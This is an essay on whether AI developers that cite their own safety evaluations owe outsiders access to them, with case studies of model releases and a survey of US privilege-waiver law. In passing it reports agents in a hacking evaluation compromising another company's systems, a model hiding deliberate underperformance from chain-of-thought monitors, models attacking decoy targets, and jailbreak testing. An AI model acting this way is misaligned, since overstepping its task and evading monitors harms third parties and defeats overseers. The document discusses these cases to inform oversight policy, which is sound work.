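# Should a developer that relies on a safety evaluation have to open it to outside scrutiny?

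## How developers use safety evaluations to justify a release

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system, and whether their safeguards would prevent such use. They publish a summary of the tests and cite the results as a reason the release is acceptable, but they keep much of the underlying evidence private. The dispute is over whether a company that relies on its own tests should have to let outsiders check them.

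### Basic terms

A *safety evaluation* tests what a model can or will do, so that its developer can judge whether the model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work. One of OpenAI's evaluations has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. For each question, the model must select all the true statements from a list and none of the false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 55.78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model that knows a great deal about viruses may still refuse to share that knowledge, so developers also test refusals and other safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, warns that tests of ability and tests of safeguards need to be kept distinct even when one document reports both.

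*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards in order to find weaknesses. A red-teamer might split a request for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into twenty innocent-looking questions. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a *jailbreak*. The UK government says evaluations and red-teaming help in deciding how to train, secure and deploy a model.

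A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Other developers have comparable policies, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

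A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. For a model with hacking skills, a developer might argue that the model refuses to attack, that monitors catch what the refusals miss, and that only vetted users get a version with looser limits. Test results then have to support each step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe such arguments as "defensible", which implies that someone will challenge them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, still called safety cases an aspiration the company was building towards.

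A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, summarising the model's tests and safeguards. Astra's covers biology, hacking, jailbreaks and the model's ability to hide its reasoning, among much else. Any system card has to condense its findings, and a short label can leave out most of a finding. Samadi's example is the card for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, which carried the label "medium" for the risk of persuasion. The model's written arguments had only marginally crossed the line from low to medium, and its voice had stayed below it.

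### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed a jump in hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

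One of the public benchmarks, ExploitBench, turned out to be a poor guide. It tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different published one and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

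OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system while they watched and gave no hints. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours. The browser took 29 hours, but the experts later found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

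Under OpenAI's framework, the finding on whether a model has reached a capability threshold "reflects holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no single score settles it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. This finding is fairly easy to believe, because Irregular's result gave OpenAI some support for arguing otherwise and the stricter rating brought it delay and expense. But the finding was a reason for caution, and OpenAI justified the release with a separate claim in the same post that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

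OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running one of its hacking evaluations had recently gone beyond their task and compromised another company's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened its rules for all its strongest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, stronger isolation of test environments, and automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. For the public release, OpenAI added similar monitors, trained Astra to refuse more requests, and at first restricted the most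 advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI then tested these protections. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at hacking, while Sol refused 59%. In another test, the company planted decoy targets around a very hard task to see whether the models would try to break into them instead of doing the work. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

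Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether the evaluations and safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, though a board committee oversees the process and the board may reverse the decision. Everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The framework also required OpenAI to stop further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified matching safeguards. In August 2026, the company paused some of the work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and announced that it would revise the framework.

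The post of 1 September presented monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as an extra layer of protection. Two days later, at launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. The system card reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI conceded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This is a serious admission, because a model that can hide its abilities can spoil the tests meant to measure them, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. More reassuringly, when testers ordered Astra to attack in the decoy test, a monitor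 that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack.

OpenAI kept revising the card after the release. On 9 September it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it corrected health-related scores because it had misconfigured the test.

### What stays inside the company

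Astra's biology tests include 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with a partner, Gryphon Scientific, and has never published. ExploitBench illustrates a sound reason for withholding them. Later models may absorb published test material in training, which would make their scores much less meaningful. But without seeing the questions, outsiders cannot judge whether they are hard or relevant to making a weapon.

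The public sees excerpts of *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of what a model did in a test, and some of these excerpts are abridged and redacted. Transcripts can reveal flaws in a test, as they did with a protein test that OpenAI has now retired. The model had to find the working candidates among five without knowing how many worked. OpenAI staff read the transcripts and noticed that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw, which nobody could have found from the scores alone.

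If a developer leaves out a model's failed hacking attempts, the model looks more dangerous than it is, while leaving out a safeguard's failures makes the model look safer. OpenAI's experts ran "several" long hacking evaluations on real targets, and the card describes two successes without giving the number of attempts. For the automated jailbreak search, the card gives the effort (an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part alone) but not the number of jailbreaks that worked.

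*Internal dissent* is the hardest to see from outside. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. In its framework, the company promises the public the scope of the tests, the results and the reasoning for the decision, but not an account of disagreement within the group or of cases where leadership overrode the group. For Astra, the company disclosed that an internal Safeguards Report had informed the group's recommendation and leadership's judgement that the protections were sufficient, but it is not known whether anyone objected.

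The card contains a public summary of that Safeguards Report. OpenAI explained that the full version includes details unfit for publication, such as information useful to attackers. Few people would object to withholding a list of working jailbreaks, but the framework also allows OpenAI to redact material to protect its intellectual property, and outsiders often cannot tell which motive explains a given gap. Some outsiders do see more than the public. For example, METR had access to unpublished models and information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose.

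### Four legal terms

If someone sues a company, a court can force it to disclose much of what it would rather keep private. In the United States, this happens mainly through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. These could include test logs and internal emails about a release.

*Privilege* is a party's right to withhold confidential communications with its lawyer from the other side. It would cover an email in which OpenAI's staff asked a lawyer whether a sentence in the system card was legally safe, but not the test result itself, since telling a lawyer a fact does not make the fact privileged.

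*Work product* is material prepared for litigation, such as an analysis that a company's lawyers commission after an accident because they expect a claim. A separate rule protects it from disclosure, but the other side can sometimes obtain it if they show a substantial need for the facts in it and have no other reasonable way to get them. The rule usually would not cover tests that a developer runs as a routine part of a release.

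A *trade secret* is information that is commercially valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished test questions or the design of a monitor might qualify. A judge can order a company to produce its trade secrets and can limit who may read them, for example to the other side's lawyers and experts. Privileged material, by contrast, has near-absolute protection.

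These rules govern what a claimant's lawyers could obtain during a lawsuit. There is usually no lawsuit on the day of a release, when the company cites its tests to customers, investors and governments as a reason to accept its judgement. Does citing the evaluation create a duty to let others test the evaluation?

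## What counts as relying on an evaluation

A developer *relies* on a safety evaluation when it uses the evaluation as a reason for a decision or a claim. This always includes citing the result as a reason for releasing a model, or invoking it before a court or regulator to show that the developer met a legal standard. Running the test, or mentioning having run it, counts as reliance only in some circumstances.

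### Four grades of reliance

A developer makes no public commitment by running a test, but it may still take on a legal duty. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for harm done by AI systems, draws on an old rule that tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the custom of their industry. By the same reasoning, a developer that has safety logs and risk assessments would have a duty to act on them. That duty would require it to respond to a bad result but not to disclose it.

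A developer that only mentions a test gives outsiders no finding to check. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that researches questions on the web, OpenAI writes near the start that "we conducted rigorous safety testing", and it goes on to report on the tests. Had it stopped at that sentence, readers would have learned that OpenAI had tested the tool but not what it had found.

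Anthropic cited safety evaluations when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The two are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, which has looser limits in biology and hacking. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous version. If the judgement is wrong, those safeguards may be too weak, and the public bears the risk.

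A developer relies on an evaluation, in the sense used here, when it cites the result to ask people outside the company to accept a risk. OpenAI did this when it claimed that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its earlier use of a test to justify pausing some of its work on Astra doesn't count, because OpenAI was citing the test as a reason for caution and wasn't asking outsiders to accept a risk.

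A company invokes a test when it presents the test to someone with legal power over the outcome, for example to persuade a judge that it took reasonable care. The difference between praising tests in public and presenting them to a judge matters in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit alleging that hiring software discriminates.

Some statements fall close to that line. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 models, apparently because it had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from every customer. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a state body that tests advanced models), private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's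 safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic was using test results to contest an official decision, but it did so in a public post and did not argue that the results met any particular legal standard. This counts as citing, although the stakes were as high as in many court cases.

### Vague claims and borrowed results

Suppose a developer says only "we tested extensively". This is just a mention if it appears in a list of the work that went into a product. But if the developer says it to a journalist who asks whether the model is safe, it implies that the tests went well, and the developer expects it to reassure people. It seems right to treat that reply as citing a result. Otherwise a developer could avoid any duty by being vague, and the duty would fall only on companies that publish their numbers.

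A developer may also cite somebody else's test. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models assessed the risk of the model dangerously speeding up AI research as low, and said that testing by METR had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Citing METR makes the claim more persuasive, so it counts as reliance just as citing an in-house test would. Whether METR's involvement also counts as opening the evaluation depends on what METR could see and say. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported that it worked unpaid, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, and it referred readers to a later assessment for which it had seen much more internal information. A developer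 that describes a finding like this only as "consistent with" its own leaves out both METR's uncertainty and the terms of its access.

The developer usually chooses its testers, too. The UK institute had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic left it out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, so the institute's findings on Mythos 5 do not count as a test of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only Washington would be able to review the most advanced models.

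Developers sometimes carry results over from one model to another, which can be sensible. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. It skipped expert red-teaming and *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. Some results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 leave that judgement open to question. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly.

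Anthropic's case that Mythos 5 was nonetheless the stronger model drew on a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in another. The difference is large, but three runs are weak support for skipping the more expensive tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the experiment at scale. Anyone who wants to check the release of Opus 5 therefore has to check this comparison as well as the earlier work on Mythos 5.

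Sometimes outsiders cannot even tell whether the developer made such a comparison. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) first treated Pro as a separate, untested model. They later corrected this, saying that Pro was probably the same model with extra computing power for each answer and that OpenAI had handled earlier Pro versions the same way. But for GPT-5, OpenAI had measured the Pro setting's biology scores separately, on the grounds that the extra computing could raise them. Mahajan and the co-author could not find out whether OpenAI had done so again for GPT-5.4 Pro.

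An older example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who explained that the company had tested an earlier version for dangerous abilities, and that this version followed instructions less well than the one it released. The employee added that such tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous. If so, it matters a great deal which version OpenAI tested.

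### Reliance inside the company

The hardest example is a developer that tests a model and lets its own staff and software agents use it because the results look acceptable. The developer has relied on the evaluation without making any claim to anyone outside.

This kind of reliance is common and can be dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use for "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A model that pursued the wrong goals could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) adds that thieves could steal an unreleased model and employees could misuse one. The models that attacked another company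 in the Hugging Face incident were still in internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Safeguards may also be weaker for models used inside the companies than for those released to the public. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with staff of the leading developers, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports that some employees thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful ever to release. If a company keeps such a model for its own use, it will never need to justify a release, so a duty triggered by a public justification will not apply.

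Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The EU's AI Act can already apply to models that a company never releases, according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

### The argument for a duty

The case for making developers open the evaluations they cite has four premises:

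1. A developer that cites an evaluation to justify a release asks others to accept a risk on the strength of it.
2. Whoever asks this owes those people a fair chance to test the evidence.
3. The developer's own summary does not give them that chance.
4. The costs of opening the evaluation can be kept below the benefits.

If all four conditions are true, the developer must open the evaluation to outside scrutiny. This is a claim about what developers owe, and it could be correct even if no court would currently enforce it.

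Premise 3 is easy to overstate, because a detailed summary does allow some testing. Readers can see that Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 involved only three runs because Anthropic told them. But they cannot discover a flaw that the developer missed or left out. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may be true, but people tend to trust it more than the evidence justifies.

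*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives a practical idea of what a fair test requires. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of their own, although it is doubtful whether that argument informed any release. Reviewers need to know what the developer is claiming, which decision the claim supports, which system and setting it covers, and what evidence is meant to justify it. They also need the full design of each evaluation and the reasons for thinking its results will hold in real use, but few summaries contain all this information.

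Even full access to the test records would leave some claims unsettled. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a dangerous goal during testing leaves the same record as one with no such goal. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need access to the model's internal workings, and the methods for reading those are still immature. Opening the evaluation would at least let a reviewer establish that the evidence cannot support a claim that the model has no dangerous goal.

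Premise 4 depends on who sees which information. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements, sometimes after a delay. They think this would deal with most of the risk from competitors and attackers. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a reviewer found something alarming, but embarrassment is a poor reason to keep a serious risk secret.

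### Objections to the first two premises

A developer could reject premise 1 by saying that it asks for nothing. It decides for itself whether to release a model, the system card informs people of the decision, and customers who distrust the card can buy from someone else. This describes customers fairly, but other people also bear the risk. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help never chose the product, and a government has to decide whether to step in. When OpenAI published its claim that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it was addressing potential victims and governments as much as its customers.

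Premise 2 seems too strong as stated. Aircraft passengers rely on tests they will never see, and nobody thinks the manufacturer owes each of them the data. They can reasonably trust the aircraft because a competent regulator has examined the evidence for them. Similarly, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) notes that US rules require the designers of nuclear reactors to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Premise 2 therefore holds in a more modest form, which requires that somebody independent and competent have a fair chance to test the evidence on behalf of the people at risk, but does not entitle the public to the files.

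Anthropic's dispute with the US government gives this modest version some support. Anthropic complained that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the alleged jailbreak only verbally. It wanted any power to block a model to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The parallel is imperfect because the government was issuing an order, while a developer is only making a claim. Still, Anthropic expected to examine the evidence that others were using against it, and people exposed to a model's risks can reasonably expect something similar.

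A more serious objection is that the duty should depend on the risk, whatever the developer says about it. METR took this view in 2025, arguing that if companies impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know what they are doing about those risks, and independent experts should scrutinise the measures. If two companies have equally dangerous models, and one publishes and cites its evaluations while the other publishes nothing, a duty triggered by reliance falls only on the more open company. That looks unfair and gives companies a reason to publish nothing.

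One reply is that a duty based on risk requires someone to decide which models are risky, and the main evidence is usually the developer's own evaluation. If the developer concludes that a model is harmless, the duty never applies and nobody checks the conclusion. Under a duty triggered by reliance, the developer would have to open that conclusion to scrutiny. With Opus 5, for example, Anthropic's judgement that the model was no more dangerous than Mythos 5 also determined how thoroughly Anthropic tested it. A law could avoid this circularity by using a cruder trigger that outsiders can verify more easily, such as the computing power used in training, but it would then cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

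Both duties could also exist. A company that persuades people to be less cautious has taken on a responsibility that a silent company has not, even if their models are equally dangerous. The silent company may still owe the public an explanation because it is exposing people to danger.

Defenders of the reliance trigger could instead extend it to internal decisions, so that a company would have to open an evaluation whenever it relied on the results to do something that put outsiders at serious risk. This would cover the silent developer, but only by making risk part of the trigger. The objection therefore partly succeeds, because reliance cannot be the only source of a duty to open evaluations. It can still be one source, and it is useful where people disagree about the level of risk.

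### Who should decide, and who has to prove what

OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing largely to the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, quotes its promise to work with outside testers "if we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing". The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion. There is a reasonable case for this discretion, since a developer often knows best which details would help an attacker, and OpenAI did bring in several outside firms to test Astra. But a company with this discretion can stop inviting a tester, as Anthropic did with the UK institute. Anthropic itself does not defend complete discretion, since it says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

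*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* takes a middle position in which sharing is still mostly voluntary. It recommends that developers share safety cases with outsiders, especially governments, and "consider" giving redacted versions to researchers and the public.

Requiring developers to open the evaluations they rely on to outside scrutiny would remove some of this choice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* comes close to proposing this. It recommends that when a safety case depends on evaluations, developers give reviewers enough detail to judge whether the tests are valid and relevant, but it presents this as good practice and does not call for a legal obligation.

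Others would require the developer to prove that its model is safe, whether or not it has cited any test. Wasil and colleagues call this *affirmative safety*. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable risk for each type of harm, and the developer would have to show that it stayed below the limit. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also places the responsibility on developers, and adds that governments will need the expertise to evaluate what companies tell them.

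*Taking control* (2023) goes further and would prohibit AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer first demonstrated safety, with government inspectors auditing the results. It criticises company policies built around tests for dangerous abilities because, in its view, they reverse the burden of proof by letting development continue until somebody finds a danger. OpenAI's treatment of Astra only partly fits this description, because the company restricted some of its work before it was sure of the danger.

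Developers may be unable to meet an unconditional burden of proof. *Taking control* concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden goals suggests that better behavioural tests alone will not solve the problem. A demand for proof could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models. Some supporters would accept that, given how bad the worst outcomes could be.

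A duty triggered by reliance requires much less. A developer with weak evidence could comply by opening it to scrutiny and still release the model, unless a customer, a court or a government stopped it. Anyone who wants to prevent dangerous releases therefore needs a further rule about what the evidence must show. They would still have reason to want evaluations opened, because an inspector who sees only the developer's summary cannot judge whether the developer has met that rule.

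## Reliance in court and the loss of privilege

If a party in a US court relies on privileged communications or work product to support a claim, a judge may order it to hand over what the other side needs to test that claim. Lawyers call this *at-issue waiver*.

Suppose a company's lawyer investigates a complaint and writes a confidential report. Someone sues, and the company answers that it behaved properly because it investigated and acted on the results. The opponent has to contest an investigation that only the company has seen, so they ask the judge for the report. Judges often say that a party cannot use privilege as both a sword and a shield, so if the judge finds that the company has put the investigation at issue, the company can no longer withhold the parts that bear on its defence.

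### Paknad v. Superior Court

*Paknad v. Superior Court* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, concerns an employer but closely resembles a dispute over safety testing. Michelle Paknad made two complaints of discrimination, harassment and retaliation while working for Intuitive Surgical. The company hired a lawyer, Andrea Smethurst, who interviewed witnesses, reviewed documents and wrote two reports. Paknad received a summary of the findings but not the reports.

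Paknad sued Intuitive after it fired her. The company raised an avoidable-consequences defence, which can reduce damages if an employer took reasonable steps against harassment and the employee could have avoided some of the harm by using them. It told the court that it had "thoroughly investigated every allegation" by hiring "an independent, outside investigator".

In 2024 the appeal court held that Intuitive had waived its protection, and ordered it to produce the reports once the trial judge had privately checked whether any parts should stay secret. Intuitive gave the judge 437 pages and a second copy marked with proposed redactions. These removed every factual finding and much of the conclusions, and would have let Paknad read what the witnesses said but not whom the investigator believed. The trial judge accepted all the redactions, reasoning that a lawyer's impressions and opinions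 are "not discoverable under any circumstances".

The appeal court overturned that decision in March 2026. It held that Intuitive had waived protection for all of Smethurst's factual findings about Paknad's allegations, and for any other information relevant to the scope or adequacy of the investigation. The waiver included *core work product*, a lawyer's own impressions and opinions, which California otherwise protects absolutely.

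The court reasoned that the findings mattered whether or not Intuitive had followed them. If the company had ignored them, they would count against its claim to have responded properly. If it had followed them, its response was only as good as the investigation. And because Intuitive had vouched for the independence of its investigator, Smethurst, Paknad was entitled to see how she had reached her findings and to look for bias. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that told a court its red-teamers were thorough and independent but withheld what they found.

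Intuitive also argued that Paknad already had enough material to contest its defence. The court declined to limit disclosure on that basis, because the scope of a waiver depends on what the company has put at issue. That seems right, since a company is poorly placed to judge how much evidence its opponent needs.

Some material stayed protected. Paknad seemed to accept that Intuitive could withhold purely legal advice. Intuitive could also withhold findings about another complainant, unless they bore on how well it had investigated Paknad's complaints. The court sent the remaining redactions back to the trial judge for another private review. This time, the judge had to release any passage that bore on the scope or adequacy of the investigation, instead of asking whether it contained a lawyer's opinions.

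Private review lets a judge check a company's redactions without showing the opponent anything that should stay secret, but it works only if the judge sees everything. Intuitive's supposedly unredacted copy still had redactions in four emails, which the company said was inadvertent.

*Paknad* built on two earlier California decisions. In *Wellpoint* (1997), an appeal court held that an employer waives privilege and work-product protection if it defends itself by showing that it investigated a complaint and acted on the findings. In *Jones* (2021), a prosecutor accused of rejecting jurors for discriminatory reasons said that he had used an undisclosed rating system. The state's Supreme Court held that he had waived protection for notes containing information about the system. The rating system resembles an unpublished safety evaluation because it was offered as proof of proper conduct without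 being disclosed.

Other states may set different limits. Justia's *Fenceroy v. Gelita USA, Inc* reports that an employer in Iowa that relied on its lawyer's investigation lost privilege and some work-product protection, but the ruling did not extend to work product containing the lawyer's opinions.

A company can also rely on an investigation without waiving privilege. In *Callahan v. HSBC Securities (USA) Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 2025), a former employee claimed that the bank had dismissed him in retaliation for raising concerns. HSBC answered that it had acted on the results of a lawyer-supervised investigation into his trading. The judge refused to order HSBC to release the privileged documents. HSBC was citing the results as its factual reason for the dismissal, and was not claiming that the quality of its investigation shielded it from liability. It had also already produced the investigation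 report and interview memos, so the former employee had a fair chance to challenge its account.

A developer might try to use this distinction by saying that it released a model because the tests found no serious jailbreak, which would explain its decision. But if it argued that the release was careful because the tests were good enough, it would put their quality at issue, much as Intuitive did.

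### Broad and narrow tests

Courts disagree about what puts protected material at issue. The broadest test comes from *Hearn v. Rhay*, a 1975 case about a prisoner in Washington state. He claimed that officials had held him without a hearing in filthy isolation cells that they called a mental health unit. They pleaded good faith but withheld the state attorney general's legal advice to them. Chief Judge Neill, in *Memorandum and Order*, ruled that a party waives privilege when three conditions hold:

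1. The party asserts the privilege as a result of its own affirmative act, such as filing a suit or raising a defence.
2. That act makes the protected information relevant to the case.
3. Withholding the information would deny the opponent something vital.

Neill meant this to be a narrow exception for civil rights suits against state officials, and required the prisoner to make a substantial showing that his case had merit. The prisoner had done so, partly with sworn statements that the official, Rhay, had persisted after the attorney general warned him that his conduct was unconstitutional. But the three conditions themselves are very broad. Privileged documents are often relevant to a lawsuit, and the most damaging ones are often vital.

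The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this approach in *Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Inc. v. Home Indemnity Company* (1994). Rorer had bought Armour, the maker of a blood-clotting product that patients said had infected them with HIV. The companies' insurers refused to cover the resulting claims and demanded to see earlier assessments of Armour's legal liability, arguing that these would show what the companies had expected when they bought the insurance.

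The court held that a party waives privilege only when it tries to prove a claim or defence by disclosing or describing what its lawyer said. It is not enough that the party's state of mind is relevant to the case. The judges worried that if relevance were enough, clients would face the greatest risk of disclosure on the matters where they most needed candid advice. They also treated work product separately, so waiving privilege would not automatically open the lawyers' own files.

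But under *Rhone-Poulenc*, a company cannot hide facts by sending them to its lawyers. The court wrote, "Facts are discoverable, the legal conclusions regarding those facts are not." A developer would have to disclose that it knew a safeguard had failed, but could withhold its lawyer's estimate of the damages it might owe.

The Second Circuit's *Pritchard v. County of Erie* (2008), usually called *In re County of Erie*, also adopted a narrow test. Former detainees had sued over strip searches at a county jail, and the trial judge used *Hearn* to order the release of ten emails between county lawyers and the sheriff's office. The Second Circuit reversed the order, holding that a party loses privilege this way only if it relies on privileged advice to make its claim or defence. The county argued only that the searches were lawful or had broken no clearly established right, and a court could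 decide both points without knowing what the county's lawyers had advised. The Second Circuit allowed the detainees to raise the matter again if the county later relied on good faith or legal advice.

*The “at Issue” Doctrine* describes an intermediate approach, in which some courts consider whether a party's position will inevitably force it to disclose and rely on privileged communications.

Claiming good faith puts privilege at particular risk. In the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Bilzerian* (1991), Bilzerian, an investor, faced securities fraud charges, partly because he had described money raised from other people as "personal funds". He wanted to testify that he had believed this was lawful, without answering questions about what his lawyer had told him. The trial judge ruled that such testimony would open him to those questions, and the appeal court agreed. He could still deny criminal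 intent, or have his lawyer argue good faith for him, without exposing their communications. He did not testify about his good faith, according to casebriefsco's *United States v. Bilzeria*. He was convicted and sentenced to four years in prison.

Because courts use different tests, the same developer could have to disclose more in one court than in another. *Paknad* binds trial courts in California, where many of the chatbot injury suits are pending. Federal courts usually apply state privilege law to state-law claims, but have their own rules on work product.

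### How far the waiver reaches

A party that discloses one protected document does not necessarily have to disclose every other document on the subject. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), when a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency waives protection, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver is intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and they "ought in fairness to be considered together".

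If a developer's lawyers commission two confidential reports on the same safeguard, and the developer deliberately gives a federal agency the favourable one but withholds the other, a court could later order it to produce the unfavourable report in a lawsuit. Disclosing the favourable report by accident would not remove the other report's protection. The federal rule on waiver by disclosure does not cover cases in which a party relies on protected material without disclosing it, so courts must decide those under their own precedents.

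Courts often limit the waiver of privilege even when a party uses privileged material in a lawsuit. The law firm Proskauer (2010) describes *Hernandez v. Tanninen*, in which a plaintiff used a statement and some notes from his former lawyer to oppose the city he was suing. The trial judge ordered him to produce 35 protected documents. The Ninth Circuit held that using some of the lawyer's evidence had not created an unlimited waiver.

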